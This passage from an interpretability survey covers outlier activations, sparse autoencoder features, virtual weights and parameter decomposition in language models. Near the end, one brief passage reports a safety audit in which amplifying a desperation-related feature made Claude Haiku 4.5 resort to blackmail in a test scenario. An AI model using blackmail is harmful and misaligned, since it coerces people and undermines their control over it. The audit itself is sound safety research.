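| Massive activation | A few coordinates of the network's own vector | The first token and some punctuation | A coordinate exceeds 1,000 times the average |
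| Outlier dimension | One coordinate of the network's own vector | Most or all | A coordinate stays near 1,000 on every input |

Extreme values in a feature and in the network's own activations can occur separately. A feature may fire very strongly because a text is full of its topic, even though the network's activation vector has an ordinary length. A massive activation may not make any feature fire if the autoencoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

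An outlier-only feature is silent or weak on ordinary inputs and fires almost only when the network's activations are extreme. To make this measurable, a researcher could first collect the set $X$ of extreme token positions in a layer, for instance the 0.1% with the longest activation vectors. Two numbers then describe each feature $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in X} f_i(x_t)}{\sum_{t} f_i(x_t)}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\max_{t \notin X} f_i(x_t)}{\max_{t} f_i(x_t)}$$

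The share $s_i$ is the fraction of the feature's total activation that falls on extreme positions, and $r_i$ is its highest value elsewhere divided by its highest value overall. A feature could count as outlier-only if $s_i$ is at least 0.95 and $r_i$ is at most 0.05. Both conditions are needed. Suppose that in a text of 1,024 tokens, a feature fires at 156 on the first token and at 1 on fifty ordinary ones. Then $r_i$ is only 0.006, but $s_i$ is 156/206, or 0.76. About a quarter of the feature's activation is on ordinary text, and that may be the part that matters for the output. The feature should also fire some minimum number of times, so that a single odd token can't qualify it.

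We found no published count of outlier-only features by layer, under this definition or a similar one. Existing studies give layer profiles for massive activations, outlier dimensions and features that fire very often, but these can't replace that count. An autoencoder might use many features, one or none to reconstruct a massive activation, and the number could vary by layer.

### Where massive activations occur

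*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) locates massive activations in Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B. It counts a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value is more than 1,000 times the layer's average absolute value. In the residual stream, these outliers appear in the early layers, persist through the middle ones and fade in the last few. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, on the first token and on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as "." and "_".

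Massive activations persist because later layers only add to the residual stream. In the second layer's MLP, unusually large weights make a few neurons respond extremely strongly, and the MLP's output weights write the result into particular coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533. The huge values stay there until the final layers gradually cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. A plot of massive activations by layer therefore mostly shows how long one early contribution lasts.

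At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can draw on, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is useful. An and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations attract a large share of this weight, but that the vectors the heads copy from them are comparatively small. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a token whose copied vector is close to zero, the remaining tokens contribute only a tenth of what they would have contributed with the full weight. They conclude that massive activations let the model strengthen or weaken a head's output depending on the context.

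Such a token can be important to the computation without carrying information about the topic. It can also strongly affect an autoencoder's training. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, the squared length is about 4,096. A single coordinate of 1,000 adds a million, so failing to reconstruct it adds as much squared error as failing completely on about 244 ordinary tokens. Training therefore strongly favors using features on these positions, unless researchers leave the positions out of the training data or rescale the vectors.

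### Features that peak on the first token

Features that respond strongly to the start of a text do exist, and their labels can conceal it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied public autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 features. They list eight features whose recorded maximum occurs only on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Four of them are:

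| Layer | Automatic label | Maximum activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | occurrences of the word "this" | 245.0 |
| 10 | numerical data related to years and events in history | 123.5 |
| 20 | monetary values and financial information | 156.0 |
| 30 | topics related to skincare and personal well-being | 131.0 |

The list contains two hand-picked examples from each of four layers, so it does not show how common such features are or where they cluster.

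In a model like Llama, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The beginning-of-text token has nothing before it, so the network computes the same vector for it in every text. The "monetary values" feature must therefore reach the same 156 at the start of a bank statement and at the start of a recipe. This is its highest activation, yet it carries no information about the text, including whether the text is about money. The label doesn't include the start of the text, although every text the labelling model was given began with this token.

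When Ronge and colleagues amplified the money feature, the model's output changed in line with the feature's label, though steering with features of this kind was somewhat more erratic than with others. A weight-loss feature, which reaches 100.5 on the first token, behaved similarly. So the money feature's direction affects how the model writes about money, even though its strongest activation has nothing to do with money.

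This has at least two possible explanations. The feature may have two roles, one structural and one related to money. Or the autoencoder may need many directions to reconstruct the unusual vector at the first position, and the "money" direction happens to be one of them, which would make the 156 a by-product of reconstruction. An ablation could help distinguish these explanations by setting the feature to zero only at the first position, and then only at all the other positions. If removing it from the first position changed the output on texts unrelated to money, the feature would have a structural role.

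It is also unclear whether the "monetary values" feature is outlier-only. That depends on how much of its total activity falls on ordinary text, which a maximum value cannot show. Firing on the first token is not unusual in itself. The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues used as their well-behaved example fires there about as strongly as on texts about coffee.

### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

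An outlier dimension is extreme on most inputs, not only at special positions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for such dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median value was in the top 1% of this ranking. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand coordinates.

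To find out what these dimensions do, the team set them to zero, and in a separate test set every other dimension to zero. They measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Without them | With only them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
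| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens over the whole dataset, compared with 7,504 for the full model. It predicted "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

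The mechanism is easy to see in the last layer, because the logit of a token $v$ is a sum over coordinates. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, $h_d$ the activation of coordinate $d$, and $U_{vd}$ the weight that connects it to the token, then

$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_{d \in O} h_d\,U_{vd} + \sum_{d \notin O} h_d\,U_{vd}$$

Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions. For the common words they promote most, they contribute about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. When a rarer word fits the context, the other dimensions outweigh them. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions make the model predict common words by default. Gemma-9B and OPT-13B barely depend on theirs, and stable-12b also departs from the pattern in several tests.

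Massive activations and outlier dimensions are also distributed differently across layers. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier dimensions tend to be most numerous in the last layer, and that most of the outliers there are not outliers in earlier layers. They found no massive activations in the last layer when they applied An and colleagues' criterion, as one would expect if the final layers cancel them. A claim that "outliers" are concentrated in early or late layers is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which kind it refers to.

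### How outlier dimensions keep features from firing

Outlier dimensions can also determine which features an autoencoder learns. A feature that never fires is dead and takes up a place in the dictionary without describing anything. With the same settings, autoencoders for GPT-2 have almost no dead features, while those for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure, have over 70%. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) attributes most of this difference to outlier dimensions.

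Let $\mu$ be a layer's average activation vector and $\sigma$ the vector of its standard deviations, one per coordinate. Simon and colleagues define the severity of a layer's outliers as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Before training starts, the autoencoder's offsets are zero, so the value that feature $i$ passes to its threshold is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights. The left-hand term is the same for every input, and only the right-hand term depends on the text. Suppose that one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate gets +10 from it on every input and always fires. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. What the two features might have detected in the other coordinates makes no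 difference.

The death rate follows from the same decomposition. If the weights start out in random directions, the constant term differs between features with a spread proportional to $\|\mu\|$, while the varying term fluctuates between inputs with a spread proportional to $\|\sigma\|$. Among $N$ inputs, the largest fluctuation is about $C$ standard deviations, with $C \approx 4.26$ for 100,000 inputs. A feature is dead if its constant term is too negative for even that fluctuation to lift it above zero, which has probability

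$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature must also reach the top $k$ of $n$ features on at least one input. This raises the bar, and the probability of never firing becomes approximately

$$P(\text{never fires}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

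For 8,192 features of which 64 can be active at once, the formulas give:

| Severity γ | Never above zero | Never fires under TopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

At a severity of 1, only about one feature in 100,000 would never rise above zero. The TopK approximation is reliable only for severities above about 3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate before training was 0.82 for deaths from never rising above zero and 0.89 for deaths from never ranking in the top k.

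Dead features can revive during training, but often too slowly to help. A feature stuck below zero receives no training signal of its own, so it can revive only once the autoencoder's offset has learned the average vector. In artificial data with a severity of 30 or more, the offset had moved only 50–70% of the way to the average vector after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

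The remedy is to mean-centre from the start, subtracting the average vector so that the constant term disappears. In AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of features that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%. In ESM3, a protein model, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Centring was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which four directions contain 99% of the variance. Most features still lost the competition until the team equalised the variance between directions.

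Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead features for every language model they tested, so this kind of feature death is mainly a problem for models of proteins, genomes and images. The share of dead features varies strongly with depth. In ESM3, over 80% of features were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones. Anyone who counts a type of feature across ESM3's layers without allowing for this could easily mistake a change in the number of live features for a change in what the model represents.

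The analysis also suggests one way outlier-only features could arise. The formula predicts slightly too many dead features in layers where activations have heavy tails, meaning that very large fluctuations are more common than under a normal distribution. In those layers, a rare extreme input can push a feature with a moderately negative constant term above zero. Such a feature fires only on extreme inputs and receives a training signal only from them, so it could plausibly come to specialise in them. Simon and colleagues observed this effect before training, and whether such features survive training is an open question.

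Mean-centring would not remove a massive activation on the first token. If a coordinate is 1,000 on one token in 1,024 and near zero on the rest, its average is about 1, and subtracting that leaves about 999.

### Features that fire very often

Severe outlier dimensions in a layer cause the opposite of feature death in features that happen to align with the average vector, which fire on nearly everything, whatever the text. But in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that features that fire very often in language models are often not artefacts. They studied dense features, which typically fire on 10–50% of tokens, mainly in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

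The team removed the subspace spanned by the dense features' directions from the layer 25 activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features reappeared. Dense features therefore depend on something in the activations, not only on the training procedure. As Chughtai and Bushnaq would point out, the model need not use everything in its activations, so this test alone doesn't show that dense features have a function.

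Interventions provide better evidence for some of these features. Near the end of the network, certain dense features lie mostly in directions that have little direct influence on any token's logit. The texts they fire on are hard to interpret, and the tokens they promote make little sense. But removing one pair made the model more certain, lowering the entropy of its predictions. The effect was much smaller when the team held the normalisation step fixed, which suggests that these features regulate certainty by changing how the model rescales its final vector. Like the loop counter in Smith's example, they have a recognisable role in the circuit but no topic.

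Other dense features seem to have a topic that changes with the context. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one or the other fires. In one text, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model towards one member of such a pair and used a language model to judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. The judgement was inconclusive in only 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair marks which of the text's current topics is active. Its role would then be the same in every text, but no fixed label could describe the topics it separates. They acknowledge that the features might instead represent general properties that are hard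 to name.

Researchers have measured how dense features are distributed across layers, but have not done so for outlier-only features. In Gemma 2 2B, dense features' share of the dictionary is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Dense features that track the position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10. Features that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter become dense only in the final layer. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

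Ronge and colleagues list features that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One of these, at layer 15, has a label about climate change and fires on 96.67% of tokens. Climate change can't be what makes it fire, since very few of those tokens have anything to do with it.

### How to compare layers fairly

A count by layer of features that fire only at extreme values would have to separate real differences between layers from differences in activation scale. The LessWrong post *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* measured feature activations in GPT-2 Small on 70 short texts, and the strongest activation rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11. The post counted a feature as active on a text if its activation exceeded 5.0, which is 38% of the peak at layer 6 but only 14% at layer 11. A feature that reached a quarter of its layer's peak would therefore count as active at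 layer 11 (9.3) but not at layer 6 (3.3).

A related post, *a black box made less opaque part 1*, defends a threshold of 5.0 on the grounds that it applies equally to all features and categories. That is reasonable within one layer, but between layers the same number means different things. A better threshold would be relative to each layer, such as a fixed fraction of a typical feature's 99th percentile, or of the typical length of the layer's activation vectors. (Depth profiles read from weights need no activation threshold at all.)

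The GPT-2 study also produced a false trend. Its author at first averaged over padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts to a uniform length, and averaged the network's vectors before passing them to the autoencoder. When the author corrected only the padding, specialist features appeared in five of the seven text categories at layer 6 and in all seven by layer 10, which looked like growing specialisation. When the author also encoded each token separately, all seven categories had specialist features at every layer.

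Averaging before encoding is especially harmful for rare, extreme activations. Suppose a feature's value before its threshold is 50 on one token and −1 on the other 99. Encoding each token separately shows the feature firing at 50. Averaging first gives (50 − 99)/100, or −0.49, so the feature appears not to fire.

The first token needs separate treatment too. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as firing when it reached 20% of its own maximum, which is a sensible way to compare features with different ranges. But if a feature reaches its maximum of 156 at the start of the text, the cutoff is about 31. If it never exceeded 10 elsewhere, the cutoff would exclude all its ordinary activity, and the feature would seem to fire only at extreme values. Researchers should therefore calculate maximums without the first token, and report results both with and without it, because a feature that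 fires only there would otherwise appear dead.

Rescaling the vectors only partly solves this. If researchers give every vector the same variance, then in a vector with 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate of 1,000 becomes about 64, while an ordinary coordinate of 1 shrinks to about 0.06. The extreme position no longer dominates the training loss because of its length, but nearly all of its other coordinates are now close to zero.

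Counts of outlier-only features should be divided by the number of live features in each layer. Suppose two layers each have a dictionary of 10,000 features, 100 of them outlier-only. If 9,500 features are live in one layer and 2,000 in the other, the shares are 1.1% and 5%. The sample also has to be large enough, since a feature that fires on one token in a million will usually look dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

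Even with all these corrections, separately trained autoencoders have different features in each layer, so a researcher can compare their statistics but not follow one feature through the network. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training a single autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer. It treats each layer's vector as a separate training example, so the same feature can fire at any depth. Because vectors tend to get longer with depth, they standardised the vectors first and measured reconstruction error relative to the variance so that the layers with the largest values would not dominate.

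For a feature $j$ and a token $t$, they turn the activations at different layers into a distribution:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

$x_{t,\ell}$ is the network's vector for the token at layer $\ell$, and $h_j$ is the feature's activation on that vector. If a feature fires with activation 3 in layer 4, activation 1 in layer 6 and nowhere else, the probabilities for those two layers are 0.75 and 0.25. The average layer is then 4.5 and the variance is 0.75. A variance of zero means the feature fired at a single layer.

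Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward. Over 10 million tokens, features spread over many layers. The variance in layer within a typical feature was 54–88% of the total variance over all features, depending on the model. But for any one token, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. A feature therefore tends to fire at one layer on one token and at a different layer on another, so a single "home layer" would describe it badly.

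The study did not look for outlier-only features, but its method suits them. A researcher could restrict the distribution to extreme positions and see at which layers each feature fires there. However, a massive activation that persists through twenty layers could make the same feature fire in all twenty, and counting it once per layer would make one early event look like twenty separate ones.

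## What the weights say a feature does

The layer counts in the previous studies depend on which texts the researchers ran. A feature's decoder direction is the same for every text, and so are the weights of the later layers that read from the residual stream. Multiplying the direction by those weights gives the effects the feature could have, without running any text.

### From a direction to its possible effects

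Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$. Its possible effects on a token's logit, on an attention head and on a later feature are

$$d_i \cdot u_v, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(d_i W_Q)\cdot(d_j W_K)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$$

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into logits, and $u_v$ is its column for token $v$. So $d_i \cdot u_v$ is the change in that token's logit per unit of the feature's activation. An attention head uses the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to compute a query and a key of length $n$ at each position, and attends most to positions whose keys match the query. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well a query from feature $i$ matches a key from feature $j$. The vector $e_j$ is the encoder row of a feature in a later layer. Researchers call $V_{ij}$ a virtual weight because the network does not store it as a single number.

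Suppose that the residual stream has only two coordinates and that $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$:

| Weights that read from the stream | Values | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Effect if the feature fires at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output weights for "blue" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | +5 |
| Output weights for "seven" | (1, 0) | 0.6 | +3 |
| Output weights for "the" | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder row of a later feature | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1 |

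If a head has query weights (1, 0) and key weights (0, 2), the feature produces a query of 0.6, and a second feature with direction (0, 1) produces a key of 2. The attention score is their product, 1.2, so positions where the first feature fires will tend to attend to positions where the second fires.

The feature seems to promote "blue", but it also adds 3 to the logit of "seven". The effect on "seven" may be an accident. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the directions of at least two of the three tokens must overlap, whether or not the overlap is useful.

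### Semantic features and tied embeddings

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng apply these products to public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A feature counts as semantic if it passes the three tests mentioned earlier. The tokens it most promotes must have similar spellings (measured in single-character edits) and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 must have low entropy. For each test, Liu and Deng use the median at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, as the cutoff for all layers. They run the same tests on the input side, multiplying the feature's encoder weights by the token embeddings to predict which tokens make it fire.

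On average, 25.6% of features in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama count as semantic on the output side. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. In Gemma 2 9B, the share rises to 50.5% with a cutoff at the 25th percentile and falls to 10.0% with one at the 75th. The scores have no natural gap between semantic and other features. The pattern across layers depends less on the cutoff. The output-side profiles at each of these cutoffs have a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ones.

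In both Gemma models, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. The first version of the paper reported this U-shape for semantic features in general, but the revised version limits the claim to models with tied embeddings. In Llama, which has untied embeddings, input-side semantic features are concentrated in early layers and output-side ones in late layers. The shares of the two kinds cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%.

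A model with tied embeddings uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score tokens at the end. If an early feature only records that the current token is "cat", its decoder direction will probably resemble the embedding of "cat". With tied embeddings, that direction also raises the logit of "cat", so the feature seems to promote the word even if its role is to pass the input token's identity to later layers. With separate matrices, the same feature can score highly on the input side without scoring highly on the output side. The early part of Gemma's U-shape may therefore consist largely of features that recognise tokens rather than predict them.

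To check the tests, Liu and Deng showed another language model the top five tokens of each feature in a sample and asked whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the test results in about 90–94% of cases. But the sample left out ambiguous features, because it included only those that passed all three tests or failed all three.

They also ablated semantic features. For up to 100 features per layer, they took the text on which the feature fired most strongly, set the feature to zero where it peaked, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for non-semantic features that fired at the same position. The effect on the whole prediction was often small, so a feature in an early layer can clearly affect its top token but have little influence on what the model writes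 next. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, the top token's logit changed by 1.4, but the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, a measure of how much they differ, was only 0.036. At layer 40, the figures were 7.1 and 0.38.

### Features that direct attention

Liu and Deng calculate an attention score $s_{ij}$ for every pair of features in a layer and every head in the next. They then apply a softmax, which turns each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1, as if the feature attended to every feature in the dictionary at once. A feature is a query specialist if more than 95% of its attention goes to ten features in at least one head. It is a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

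| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Over half of the features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, but most of them specialise in only a few heads. The number of specialists in both Gemma models rises and falls every two layers, which matches how Gemma's layers alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama's layers do not alternate this way, and Llama shows no such pattern.

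Liu and Deng also report that features take part in attention most in the middle layers. Gemma's average score is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in between, while Llama's is negative almost everywhere but largest in magnitude in the middle. This is weaker evidence than the rhythm, because they average each query's scores over all keys. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores changes their average but not their softmax shares. The averages could therefore peak in the middle layers even if attention there were no more selective than elsewhere.

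The paper tests whether semantic features take part in attention less than other features by adding up each feature's ten highest scores in every head. In Gemma, and in the later layers of Llama, semantic features tend to have lower totals, although the two groups overlap substantially. In Llama's early layers, features that are semantic on the input side can have higher totals than the rest. So one feature can both detect a token and direct attention, and a clear token label may omit the second role.

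Ablation supports the scores. In 93–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did. The typical KL divergence was about 100 times as large. For key hubs the ratio was 9 to 37, though removing one changed the attention it received from later positions by only about 0.1 percentage points on average.

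These ratios probably overstate the effect of alignment with the attention weights. Each comparison feature fired at the same position as the specialist and had a decoder direction of similar length, but it may have fired much less strongly. The text was chosen because the specialist fired most strongly on it, while the comparison feature only had to be active. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a feature that fires ten times as strongly could produce a ratio of 100 with no better alignment. The test also used only one text per feature, so it gives little evidence of how often the feature directs attention on ordinary text.

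### Links that never operate

Even an exact product may describe a link that has no effect on real text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in networks small enough to tell useful links from accidental ones. One network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The entries of $W^\top W$ are the virtual weights between features. Each feature only has to reproduce itself, so only the diagonal weights are useful. The others, called interference weights, exist because 100 directions cannot all be at right angles in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive both in the original network and in a second copy trained from a different random start, but the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. In a more complex network, useful weights and interference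 weights overlapped in size, so a size cutoff would not separate them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study from Anthropic, identifies such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. For example, when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make the prediction worse.

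The study measures the effectiveness of a weight as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. If a weight only promotes a token with almost no chance of coming next, this variance is close to zero. A separate measure, helpfulness, is how much the model's loss rises when the researchers remove the weight. "Utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best continuations of "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved it down and put "E", the correct ending, in second place.

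Writing out every virtual weight turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The helpful weights still outnumber the original parameters, so the network is not simple even without the rest. Large weights are sometimes misleading, but a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the tokens that begin Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful.

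Another feature in the same model shows why a single link can mislead even when it is large. The feature fires on newlines, but its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from token positions, which, taken alone, suggest that it tracks position in the text. Attention carries a second set of position inputs, and the two sets add up to a nearly constant value, so position has little net effect on the feature. The feature also fires weakly on whitespace tokens, even though they have its strongest negative weights on the direct path.

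The products also leave out nonlinear steps. If a later feature needs an input of 3 before it fires, a contribution of 1 has no effect unless other features supply the rest, and MLPs in between may amplify or cancel the contribution. The model also normalises the residual stream as a whole, so a feature's effect depends on everything else in the stream. Liu and Deng instead rescale each direction separately. They found that this barely changes the ranking of features compared with no rescaling, but neither version accounts for the rest of the stream. Their attention scores also cover only the next layer, so a feature that directs attention three layers later can appear to have no role.

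### Adding information about firing

In a large model, measuring how every virtual weight affects the loss would be far too expensive. The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained have up to 30 million features, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that. They instead weight each link by how its two features fire together, using what they call target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

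$$V_{ij}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation on it. For a cross-layer transcoder, $V_{ij}$ sums the source's decoder vectors for all the layers before the target.

For example, a link with a virtual weight of 3 between features that never fire together has a TWERA of 0. A link with a virtual weight of only 0.2 has a TWERA of 1 if the source averages 5 when the target fires. TWERA removes much of the interference but, as Ameisen and colleagues note, it also ranks some links with tiny weights near the top. Like the co-activation scores, it handles inhibition badly, since a link scores 0 if its source always silences its target.

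They avoided co-firing statistics in a narrower case by studying only features active on a particular task. For two-digit addition, they kept the features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. Features for the numbers being added feed features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and these feed features for sums ending in 5. This method still uses activations to choose the features, but not to score the links between them.

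### Predicting which feature changes the answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests whether downstream connections help predict a feature's effect. It begins with two features for green that both fire on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. They have similar top examples and promote similar tokens, but inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

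The feature that changed the answer connects downstream to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feature connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The two features act in different circuits, but their top examples did not show which circuit each belongs to.

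The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and varied the information it received. They scored the rank of the correct feature as

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

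so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. To prevent the order of the candidates from affecting the result, they placed the correct feature in each position twice.

| Information about each feature | Average score | Equivalent rank among four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top activating examples | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Examples and top output tokens | 0.446 | 2.34 |
| Examples and downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 | 2.14 |
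| All of these | 0.355 | 2.07 |

With only the examples, the ranking was barely better than chance, partly because the team deliberately chose features that looked alike. Adding downstream features helped more than adding output tokens. But even with all the information, the correct feature would on average rank about second out of four. Ten groups is a small sample, and the report gives no margin of error. The team presents the results as preliminary.

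TWERA multiplies the virtual weights by co-firing statistics, so the gain also does not show that the weights alone contain the missing information. A list of downstream features that only fire along with the candidate might also have helped. Ranking the same downstream features by co-firing alone, and then by virtual weight alone, would show how much each contributes.

The team also used downstream connections in a safety audit. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. That feature was also the only one of the group that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when amplified.

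### Splitting the weights themselves

All these methods start from the features of an autoencoder or a transcoder. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into parts, aiming for a split in which only a few parts are needed on any one input. The original method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and tested it on small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

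They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c w_c\, r_c^\top$$

Each part, or subcomponent, reads its input along the direction $r_c$ and writes along $w_c$. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows computations in superposition. A second network estimates each part's importance at each token position, from 0 to 1. The model should work equally well when a part with importance 0.3 is set to any strength between 30% and 100%, or when a part with importance 0 is set to any strength between 0% and 100%.

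Training tests this by weakening the unimportant parts in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. Two parts may cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. Testing different combinations forces the method to count both as important. Other terms in the objective favour using few parts at each position and penalise parts that are important on many inputs.

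The decomposition produced 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of them were used overall, with an average of 205 at each position. Many parts in the attention layers span several heads, whereas Liu and Deng score each head separately. For instance, one query part that responds to certain forms of "to be" works with a key part to detect "it" followed by one of those forms. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

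Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish how strongly a part responds to its input from how important it is for the output. A part may respond strongly but not matter if later parts suppress its effect. Even with this distinction, people interpret the parts largely by reading the texts on which they are important.

With all its parts at full strength, the decomposed model performs about as well as the original did after 82% of its training, but with only the parts of non-zero importance, that figure falls to 12%. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. In a comparison of MLP layers, the method lost less performance than transcoders with a similar number of active parts, but this consistent advantage disappeared when the team trained both on the same objectives.

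A network's weights also may not be a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues describe a network that has to double two features represented in opposite directions along one axis. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but they note that this is less natural when features share a weight only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their results, where some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or strongly negative along the direction the part reads.

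## Grouping features by their connections

Virtual weights and attributions each describe one link at a time, and a language model has too many links for anyone to read. Researchers therefore use the links to group features, in two different ways. They can group features that influence each other, or features that respond to the same things and have the same effects.

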